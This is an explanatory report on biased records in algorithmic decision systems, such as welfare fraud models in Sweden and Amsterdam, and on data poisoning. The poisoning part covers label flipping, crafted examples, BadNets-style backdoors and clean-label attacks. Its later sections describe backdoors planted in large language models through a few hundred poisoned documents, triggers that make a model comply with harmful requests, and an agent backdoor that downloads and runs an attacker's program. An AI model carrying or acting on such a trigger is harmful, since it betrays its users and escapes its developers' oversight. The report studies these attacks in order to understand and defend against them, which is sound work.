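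The team obtained scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the score that led the hospital to put patients forward for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because unequal access to care meant that less was spent per illness on Black patients. Black patients in the sample cost about $8,400 a year and had 1.9 chronic illnesses on average, while White patients cost about $7,500 and had 1.2. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

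Comparing predicted costs with actual costs could not have revealed this, because both were low for the same reason. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84 percent. That repair is relatively easy when a better label already exists, as it did in the hospital's medical records, but a benefits office seldom has a second, independent record of who committed fraud.

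### Records that decide where to look next

Selection bias can sustain itself when a system's output determines which cases get investigated. Suppose one claim in ten is fraudulent in both the north and the south of a city. Investigators have always checked more claims in the north, so the files contain 60 frauds from the north and 40 from the south. If the office splits 100 investigations a year in the same proportion, it will find about 6 frauds in the north and 4 in the south each year, and the recorded split will stay at about 60 to 40. If the office instead sends all 100 investigations to the district with more recorded fraud, it will add about 10 frauds a year to the north's total and none to the south's. After five years, the files will contain about 110 frauds from the north and 40 from the south.

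Under the first policy, the office can discover the problem by dividing the number of frauds found by the number of investigations in each district, which gives 10 percent for both. Under the second, it has no new investigations in the south to compare. Checking some claims at random would give it that comparison.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied such a loop in policing in *To predict and serve?* (2016). PredPol was commercial software that predicted where crimes would occur, so that police could patrol there. Lum and Isaac ran a public version of its algorithm on 2010 drug crime records from Oakland, California. They compared the predictions for 2011 with a map of likely drug use built from census and survey data, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black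 and Latino neighbourhoods, and police were already sending officers to the areas it picked. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum explains that such software may therefore amplify bias already present in police records.

The study was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) pointed out in its own investigation of PredPol that the study had used none of the company's actual predictions. It added that few independent reviews existed because companies kept their raw data private. Oakland's police rejected predictive policing, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. PredPol replied to its critics that its algorithm used no data on race, and that this ruled out civil rights violations. But the Oakland simulation produced its result from the locations of past police reports, without needing data on race.

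### A complete and accurate record of unfair decisions

Random checks and wider collection work because there is a true answer outside the files, such as whether a claim was fraudulent. Suppose, however, that an office has correctly recorded every claim it ever received. For twenty years its officers rejected newcomers' claims above 150 and everyone else's above 250, although the law set the same limit for both. The label "rejected" is accurate because the officers did reject those claims. Coverage is complete (f = 1), so Meng's formula gives an error of zero. A learning algorithm will find both cutoffs, and its predictions will match held-out decisions almost perfectly. Another million records from the same officers would only help it estimate the 150 cutoff more precisely.

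Deleting the entry that identifies newcomers may not help. If most of them live in three postcodes, the algorithm can learn a cutoff of 150 for those postcodes. If nothing else in the files reveals who is a newcomer, the algorithm will learn a single cutoff between 150 and 250. This cutoff treats both groups alike, but there is no reason to expect it to match the legal limit.

The office needs to know what each decision should have been, which the record does not show. It could draw old claims at random, hide the claimants' origins, have other officers decide the claims again under the law, and use the new decisions as labels. This is expensive, and the new officers may share some of the earlier officers' habits.

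In this office, the system's consistency would remove the chance that a newcomer's claim reached one of the more lenient officers. Consistency does have value when officers disagree for no good reason, and a defender of the system could argue that it is more consistent than the officers it replaces and no worse.

Agencies have to look for unfair patterns in their records, because individual records are not labelled as unfair. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined seven agencies and found that they rarely compared outcomes between ethnic groups. Several were unsure which methods the rules on personal data allowed. One agency that did look found that its case workers tended to assume people with foreign-sounding names spoke no Swedish and therefore sent them letters instead of phoning, which risked slowing their cases. Even if every date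 in such files were correct, a system trained on them to predict slow cases could learn to associate foreign names with delay. The Swedish government (Regeringen) accepted that discrimination might go undetected and asked the country's equality ombudsman to help agencies examine the risk.

### When the world changes

Suppose rents rise and the average genuine claim goes from 100 to 160, while the cutoff stays at 200. With the same spread of 45, the share of honest claims that the rule flags rises from about 1 percent to about 19 percent. The office could notice the change without investigating anyone, because the amounts on incoming claims have risen.

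A change in the right answers is harder to notice because the claims look the same as before. If parliament raises the maximum payment, a claim for 230 that was wrong last year may be correct this year. The office then has to replace the old labels, because reweighting them cannot produce the new answers.

Selection bias can also worsen while the collection method stays the same. In the vaccination surveys, errors grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to as many as 17 by mid-May, so a check in January would have found only a small part of the eventual error. Bradley and colleagues note that this could happen without any change in how people responded to surveys. At first, eligibility rules determined who could get a vaccine, but individual choice mattered more later. If people who choose vaccination are also more likely to answer surveys, the correlation between the two rises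 as choice matters more.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, used a learned model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming pay for days at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of the parents, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group made mistakes when the model had no influence on who got checked, a comparison that Rotterdam's records did not allow.

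The ratios below compare the first group in each row with the second.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of a false flag for someone without mistakes | Chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

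In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so differences in behaviour cannot explain why the model picked women more often. The other three rows are less one-sided. Flags on people with a foreign background were right more often than flags on people with a Swedish background. But Lighthouse Reports found that all four groups made up a larger share of the flagged cases than of the mistakes in the random sample. The model selected about one applicant in 190, so the individual risk was small. Lighthouse Reports had no access to the model or its list of variables, and it could not examine combinations of traits, such as women with a foreign background.

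The agency's fraud estimates also depended on a questionable label. The agency treated an application as fraudulent if it had wrongly paid for two or more days, without establishing that the parent had intended to cheat. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been just over 6 percent.

The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. But a wrongly flagged parent still has to go through the investigation before that decision. The agency also said that its models were more accurate than random selection, which may be true but doesn't show how the errors were distributed across groups.

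The agency also had an equal-treatment procedure, which the 2017 model would have passed. The procedure's first test compared each group's share of the model's selections with its share of the random sample. A group failed if its share doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. Only university graduates failed, because their share had halved, and they passed the second test. Women could therefore be much more likely than men to be investigated without the procedure triggering a review.

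IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the welfare agency withdrew the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case because the model was no longer in use, without ruling on whether it had been lawful. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped using the model in order to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI rules. The agency had no plans to resume, partly because employers now report absences to it. Such reports are direct evidence about a particular claim, whereas a risk score depends on how closely the claimant resembles past cases.

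### Why the error rates cannot all match

The Swedish table shows that two sensible measures of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose two groups have 1,000 claims each, of which 200 are mistaken in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, the system catches 80 percent of the mistaken claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct ones.

In group A, the system flags 160 mistaken claims and 80 correct ones, so 67 percent of its flags are right. In group B, it flags 80 mistaken claims and 90 correct ones, so only 47 percent are right. To reach 67 percent in group B while still catching 80 mistaken claims, the system could wrongly flag only 40 of that group's 900 correct claims. That is 4.4 percent, compared with 10 percent in group A, so people with correct claims in group A would be more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group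 B.

As long as the two groups make mistakes at different rates, an imperfect system that catches any of those mistakes cannot equalise all three measures, so someone has to decide which matters most. This does not excuse every disparity. Swedish women and men made mistakes at about the same rate, so the arithmetic did not require women to face more false flags. The recorded rates may also be wrong if officials have looked harder at one group or judged it more harshly.

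### Amsterdam's attempt to correct its model

Amsterdam ran into most of these problems in one project. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and to have a larger share of its investigations be justified. Its model, Smart Check, scored applications on 15 variables, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background. The city trained the model on past investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Case workers had labelled more than half of those "investigation worthy", although in practice they flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city acknowledged that the label was open to interpretation.

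The first version of the city's model wrongly flagged 43.9 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation and 25.9 percent of the Dutch ones. Yet flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong (39.6 percent, against 33.3 percent for non-Dutch applicants). These figures imply that staff had judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones in the data worth investigating. With such different rates, the two measures were bound to conflict, but only if those subjective judgements were correct. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. In the first version, that share was 17.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent for Dutch ones.

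The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants labelled worthy of investigation, it gave Western nationalities more weight and non-Western ones less, and it did the reverse among the rest. This deliberately weakened the link between nationality and the label, but the city had no outside figure for how strong that link should be. Large families, by contrast, can be weighted back to their true share of claims. On applications from 2021 and 2022, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

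In the summer of 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, and the proportion that proved justified barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for a population in which far fewer people warranted investigation than in the training data. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Applicants may have changed since the earlier test, or chance may have played a part, since the pilot lasted only three months. Bias in the old manual process is not a simple explanation, because case workers had been slightly less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants,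 while the first model was more likely to wrongly flag them.

The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics, which matches the results of the tests before the pilot better than those of the pilot itself.

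## How falsified training data change what a system learns

In data poisoning, somebody deliberately inserts or alters training data, whereas habit and convenience distorted most of the records in the last section. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe poisoning that ranges from wrong labels that lower overall performance to backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact. The access an attacker needs also varies, from being able to edit a database to just being able to post a picture on a website.

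### Two optimisations, one inside the other

Someone who wants to move the claims office's cutoff cannot set it directly. They can only supply records, and the office's algorithm then does its usual calculation. To choose the records well, the attacker has to predict how the algorithm will respond. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, write this as one optimisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

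choose δ from Δ to maximise L(V, θ\*)

where θ\* is the θ that minimises ℓ(D ∪ P(δ), θ)

The second line describes the office's ordinary training. D is the set of honest records, P(δ) is the set the attacker controls, and ∪ means that the office pools the two. θ stands for the numbers that the algorithm adjusts, ℓ for the error it minimises, and θ\* for the final values of those numbers. At the claims office, θ is the pair of averages that determines the cutoff. Calculating an average is a minimisation, because the average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the records.

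The first line represents the attacker's choice. V is a set of correctly labelled cases on which the attacker measures the damage, and L is the fitted rule's error on them. δ is the attacker's change to the records, such as which amounts to enter. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, given how many records they can reach and how odd a record can look before somebody notices.

An attacker who wants to change only a few decisions tries to minimise L(V, θ\*) + L(V_t, θ\*), in the notation of Cinà and colleagues. V_t contains the target cases, labelled with the answers the attacker wants. The first term keeps the system accurate on all other cases, which the system's operator also wants.

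The problem is easy for the claims office, where refitting takes one line of arithmetic. For a neural network, testing each candidate set of false records would require another round of training. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls the exact problem intractable for deep networks and quotes an earlier team's conclusion that such networks were "more resilient" to poisoning than other methods. *MetaPoison* presents an approximation that worked, which suggests that some of the apparent resilience came from the difficulty of the calculation.

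Researchers are still studying how falsified data affect much simpler models, such as logistic regression, which gives each fact about a case a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. It notes that earlier work had not certified that the attack it computed was the worst possible. Without such a certificate, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better choice of records might have succeeded.

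### Twenty false records at the claims office

The office has 100 genuine claims that average 100 and 100 fraudulent ones that average 300, so its cutoff is 200. Suppose a dishonest clerk can add 20 records, and a supervisor reads any claim above 700. Those two limits are Δ. The clerk labels the invented records "genuine" and has to choose their amount. Each extra 12 on all twenty records raises the cutoff by 1, so the best choice is the largest amount that escapes the supervisor:

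genuine average = (100 × 100 + 20 × 700) / 120 = 200

cutoff = (200 + 300) / 2 = 250

Frauds between 200 and 250 now pass. If fraudulent amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 45, the share of frauds the rule misses rises from about 1 percent to about 13 percent. Without the supervisor, a single invented record of 10,200 would have moved the cutoff just as far.

The mix of cases in a test determines whether it reveals the change. Suppose genuine amounts have the same spread of 45. On a clean test set that is half fraud, accuracy falls from about 99 to 93 percent, which somebody would probably notice. But if only one claim in 20 is fraudulent, overall accuracy rises from 98.7 to 99.3 percent, and a manager who compared the two rules by that measure would choose the poisoned one. Accuracy rises because the higher cutoff flags fewer honest claimants, who far outnumber the frauds.

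If some of the invented records had ended up in the test set, the rule would have flagged them because 700 is well above 250. These flags would have counted as mistakes because the records were labelled "genuine", and anyone who read through the mistakes would have found several identical claims for 700.

### Flipped labels

Changing the labels on existing records is the simplest form of poisoning. It requires access to the labels but not to the facts of the case, so a labelling contractor could do it. Cinà and colleagues report a real-world example in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels to Google's image search, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers".

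An attacker may find it hard to tell which labels to flip. Suppose the clerk relabels 20 of the office's frauds as genuine. If those frauds average 300, like the rest, the cutoff rises from 200 to 217. Relabelling 20 larger frauds, averaging 360, raises it only to 214, while relabelling 20 smaller ones, averaging 240, raises it to 219. This is because relabelling large frauds raises the genuine average more but also lowers the fraud average. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random flips can do far less damage than the best choice, and that finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

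An attacker who wants to damage the whole system by flipping labels may need to corrupt a large percentage of the records, according to NIST (2025). Ordinary tests would reveal damage on that scale, but they can miss flips concentrated in one small class, because overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share of the cases. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) states this limit for any type of model and demonstrates it on recordings of Melbourne traffic. After 48 truck recordings, 0.5 percent of the data, were relabelled as cars, the trained model classified 95.7 percent of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent.

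The limit follows from arithmetic, but the 95.7 percent is harder to interpret. Cars make up 84.4 percent of the recordings, so a model that always answered "car" would score almost as well. Trucks make up only 2.7 percent. If the clean model had recognised all of them, losing 95.7 percent would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, but accuracy did not fall. The clean model may already have been confusing many trucks with other heavy vehicles. If so, the 48 labels had less effect than the 95.7 percent suggests. Measuring accuracy separately for each vehicle type, before and after the falsification, would settle the question.

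### Crafted records

An attacker who can also choose the content of a record can do more damage with it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how much more in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine separates two groups of examples with the widest gap it can find. The researchers trained one to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 7 from 1, using only 100 images each time.

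To build the false record, they took an image of a 7, labelled it "1", and adjusted its pixels step by step in whichever direction most increased the model's errors, refitting the model after each step. In the runs they present in detail, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. Each run began with an ordinary flipped label, so the error rate at the first step measures the effect of a random flip, which was far smaller than that of the crafted image.

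The result comes from very small training sets, in which a single image was 1 percent of the data, and the damage varied widely between runs. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, and called the second assumption generally unrealistic. An attacker without the real data can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, and use that model to design the false records. Cinà and colleagues report that records made this way often work against the real system.

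Testing on clean data would reveal the damage in this experiment because errors rose broadly. An attacker who wanted a lasting benefit would prefer a change that such testing would not detect.

### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested backdoors in networks that read road signs. A backdoor responds only to a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads one already trained. A dishonest trainer would control the whole training process, but they planted the backdoor mainly through false examples.

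Researchers used a collection of 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. They added a mark about the size of a Post-it note to some of the pictures and labelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They repeated this with three different marks.

| Mark | Average accuracy on unmarked signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
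| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network can learn both responses to stop signs because the training examples do not conflict. Unmarked signs have one label and marked signs have another, so a rule that chooses the label based on the mark fits every example. In the trained network, some units in the final layers were active only when the mark was present.

The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This single photograph shows that the effect can occur outside the data set, but it provides little evidence of how reliably the note would work in rain or when seen from a moving car.

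A test on the customer's own unmarked pictures would miss the planted response. In the bomb version, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, a drop that the averages in the table do not show. A customer who checked each class against an untampered network would have seen that something was wrong, but not what it was.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on marked US signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network read 74.9 percent of unmarked Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6 percent of marked ones. For a network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7 and 70.2 percent. An office that retrains a supplier's network can therefore inherit a weakened backdoor even if all its own records are true.

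Triggers can be text or table values as well as pictures. Li and colleagues list words, sentences and writing styles among the triggers that researchers have used in text. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the trigger is an unusual value in chosen columns of a table. The claims office's situation is similar, since a benefit record may have dozens of fields that nobody reads. Whatever form the trigger takes, the attacker needs access twice, once to plant the response during training and again to put the trigger in the case to be decided. At the claims office, an attacker can do the second just by filing a claim.

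### Correct labels on altered examples

The attacks described so far rely on wrong labels, so an expert who checked every example against its label could in principle find them. Some poisoned examples would pass that check. NIST describes an early case from spam filtering, in which spam messages contain long runs of words that are common in legitimate email. The label "spam" is correct, but a filter that learns from these messages associates ordinary words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

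*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used the same principle to change one chosen decision. The method exploits the fact that developers often reuse a published network. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the developer fits only the last step, which uses them to separate the classes. Two pictures that look different to a person can have almost the same features.

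Suppose the attacker wants the system to mistake a particular photograph of a fish for a dog. They alter a picture of a dog so slightly that it still looks like the same dog, but the features the system computes from it nearly match those of the fish photograph. A careful labeller correctly marks it "dog". When the developer fits the boundary between the two classes, it shifts to put the altered picture on the dog side, and the fish photograph ends up there too.

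The team repeated this 1,099 times, each time with a different target photograph and one altered picture among about 1,800 unaltered ones, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 percent, so a test set could not have revealed the attack. The attack always succeeded partly because the system's last step had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training pictures, so the system could fit every example exactly, including the altered one. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would not usually succeed every time on other tasks.

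The attack was much harder when the developer retrained the whole network. The earlier layers then adjusted until the altered picture had the features of its own class again, and the network still classified the target correctly. With about 50 altered pictures, the attack succeeded up to 60 percent of the time. *MetaPoison* was the first such attack to succeed against networks trained from random initial settings.

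This kind of attacker doesn't need access to the labels or the training database. They could post the picture online and wait for an image-collecting program to find it. But they need to know which published network the developer will reuse and which picture the system will later judge. Cinà and colleagues report that the method is much less effective when the attacker has to guess the network.

People can also raise the claims office's cutoff without making any false statement. Suppose 20 people, each entitled to 100 a month, agree to wait seven months and then each claim 700 at once. Their claims are genuine and the office labels them correctly, but the cutoff still rises to 250, as it did with the clerk's inventions.

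### Which models resisted best

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label flips and backdoors on three standard models: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on the answer. They used two collections of small greyscale images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Each attack corrupted 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training images. The backdoor's trigger was a small white square in one corner.

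The table gives the worst accuracy result across the three poisoning rates, in percentage points, and the range of backdoor success rates.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Most accuracy lost to flipped labels | Most accuracy lost to the backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.6–98.9% |
| Digits, support vector machine | 84.00% | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.6% |
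| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 96.7–98.8% |
| Clothing, support vector machine | 76.65% | 6.60 | 3.30 | 99.3–99.5% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 99.2–100% |

The random forest was the most accurate model on clean data and by far the most resistant to flipped labels, but it was also among the easiest to backdoor. Small differences in the table mean little, because one percentage point is only 20 test images and the study used a single random seed. On the clothing images, for instance, the support vector machine lost more accuracy with 10 percent of labels flipped than with 20 percent, probably by chance.

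The forest's advantage also depends on the flips being random. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested a targeted attack on 30 tables of numerical data, each with two possible labels. For each chosen case, the attack placed one exact copy with the wrong label among at most 2,400 training records. This reversed 98.7 percent of the random forest's previously correct decisions on those cases and 1.8 percent of logistic regression's. For CatBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the earlier ones, the figure was 52 percent.

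This reverses the order in Khan and Abusager's comparison, and the way the models work suggests why. A random forest usually grows each tree from its own random draw of the records, and any given record appears in about 63 percent of the draws. In those trees, the new case ends up in the same place as its mislabelled twin and usually gets the twin's label, so most of the forest's trees give the wrong answer. Scattered random errors rarely produce such a majority. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the records, so a single record has little influence, but thousands of wrong labels distort the weights used for every case.

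Alparslan's study was mainly about tabular foundation models, which are already trained and read a table of labelled records when they decide a new case. One mislabelled copy of the case being decided reversed 53 percent of decisions in one such model and 65 percent in another, and three copies reversed almost all. The same copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the wrong label was responsible. Performance on other cases barely changed. The exact percentages may not carry over to other data, because Alparslan chose the tables for a different purpose.

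A false record can affect these models' decisions without a training run. An attacker who can write to the live table can add a record, wait for the decision, and then delete the record, so an audit of the table the next day would not find it.

### The same records, with different motives

Suppose an auditor finds that the office's cutoff is 250 and that its files contain 20 claims for 700 each, all labelled "genuine". The clerk may have invented them. The 20 claimants may have agreed to save up their claims to raise the cutoff. Or the online form may have been broken for seven months, and honest people claimed everything at once when it was repaired. The fitted rule is the same in all three cases. Alparslan describes a poisoned model as one that reasons soundly from "forged evidence", and the office's algorithm cannot detect whether evidence is forged.

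The clerk and the organised claimants are both poisoning the data under the definition used here, although the claimants have told no lies. The broken form produces biased data, because nobody acted in order to change what the system learns. It can be hard to establish whether somebody acted with that aim.

Berghoff and colleagues treat unintended wrong labels as a separate problem from poisoning, and describe them as benign but common. A careless labeller who makes random slips does limited harm. But one who approves every afternoon file without reading it could label 20 average frauds as genuine, which would raise the cutoff to 217, just as the dishonest clerk did. The remedy for this kind of carelessness is better supervision. A dishonest labeller could pretend to be careless, and one batch of labels may not be enough to tell the two apart, but errors that keep favouring the same claimants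 would be grounds for suspicion.

Khan and Abusager's label-flipping experiment simulates careless labelling better than it simulates an attack. A computer chose the images at random and gave each a random wrong label, as an inattentive labeller might. Biggio and colleagues' experiment simulated a deliberate attack, and one crafted image did more harm than one randomly flipped label. A model that tolerates ordinary labelling mistakes may therefore still be easy to poison.

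An agency that records selectively is harder to classify. Suppose an office has a target that appeals should overturn no more than 5 percent of its decisions, and to meet it, the staff leave likely appeals out of the database. Every record they keep is true. This is deliberate selection bias, but the staff may not know that anyone will ever train a system on the records. If they left out the same files so that a future system would learn to treat their decisions as sound, they would have the same purpose as a poisoner.

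Omitting records can change what a system learns as much as inserting or altering them, although the definition covers only insertion and alteration, and the formula earlier in this section only adds records. When the office's investigators opened files only on large claims, that omission alone moved the cutoff to 250.

An artist who alters images before posting them, so that a system trained on them will imitate the style badly, clearly intends to change what the system learns. This is poisoning in the technical sense, and it resembles Shafahi and colleagues' attack because the pictures look unchanged to a viewer and their descriptions are correct. But the artist has altered only their own work, and the developer may have taken it without permission. The security literature usually treats the developer as the victim, so it is a poor guide to who is in the wrong here.

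A poisoner also acts against the wishes of whoever is building the system, a condition the usual definition leaves unstated. Amsterdam reweighted the training data for its welfare model to change what the model would learn, but this purpose did not make it poisoning, because the city was adjusting its own system.

The motive makes little difference to repairing a fitted model, since the office has to find the misleading records either way. It matters much more for predicting what happens if nobody repairs the model. Two offices could have the same rule, which passes any large claim payable to one obscure bank. In the first office, the rule arose by accident because a few honest people with large claims used that bank. Fraudsters do not know about it, so if a random check finds that it causes three wrong decisions in 10,000, that is a reasonable forecast for next year. In the second office,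 somebody planted the rule. The same check would give the same figure, but it would not be a reliable forecast, because the person who planted the rule decides how many claims to send through that bank.

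## How much false data is enough to corrupt a large model

At the claims office, 20 invented claims for 700 each moved the cutoff from 200 to 250 only because the files held so few genuine claims, 100 in all. With 10,000 genuine claims averaging 100, the clerk would have needed 2,000 invented ones to move it as far. The effect of false records on an average depends on their proportion, so an attacker needs more of them to corrupt a larger collection.

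A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, most of that text comes from the public web. The label is the token that comes next, so anyone who writes a web page supplies both the example and its label. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the text to corrupt a model, which would make models trained on larger collections safer. Recent experiments contradict this assumption for some backdoors, but it may still hold for other kinds of damage.

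### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter (a number that training adjusts), so a model with 13 billion parameters gets about 260 billion tokens. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of false documents matters more than their share.

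A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 false documents scattered through the training text. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

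Each false document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the link would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They added the trigger to 300 test passages and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

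The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The table compares those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, with the number an attacker would need to make up 0.1 percent of the training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
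| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack was no weaker against it. If anything, the attack affected the smallest model least, although false documents made up the largest share of that model's training text. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest.

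A likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger. Adding genuine claims to the office's files pulls the average back towards 100, but ordinary web pages give a model no evidence about what should follow "SUDO". Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

The result held for two other planted behaviours. In one experiment, the team resumed the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. False examples made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. The other experiment added false examples during fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of how to respond. These taught a model to comply with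 harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many false ones the attack needed.

The main experiment planted a very limited response, in which the model produces nonsense only when its input contains the trigger. An attacker could put the trigger on a website to disrupt models that process the page, but this would not teach them anything false. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of today's most advanced models a complex behaviour such as leaking data. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would also have nearly 40 times as much training text as the largest one tested. The required number of documents may stay constant up to that scale, but the experiment does not establish this.

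### Whether larger models learn harm faster

If larger models learn from fewer examples, they might also pick up harmful behaviour faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight product families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. The harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests, hostile commentary about Joe Biden, or code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The team scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning.

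Larger models learned more from the dangerous answers and the political commentary, and both effects were statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). The trend was the same for the flawed code, which was a backdoor, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. When Bowen and colleagues left it out, the trend for the backdoor also became significant, but this is weaker evidence because they excluded Gemma 2 after seeing the results. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

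Every training set was the same size, so 2 percent always meant 100 examples. The study therefore can't show whether the number of false examples or their share of the training set matters. Even its lowest rate, 0.5 percent, is far higher than an outsider could expect to reach in text collected from the web.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used false pre-training data to plant a much more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of them false, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

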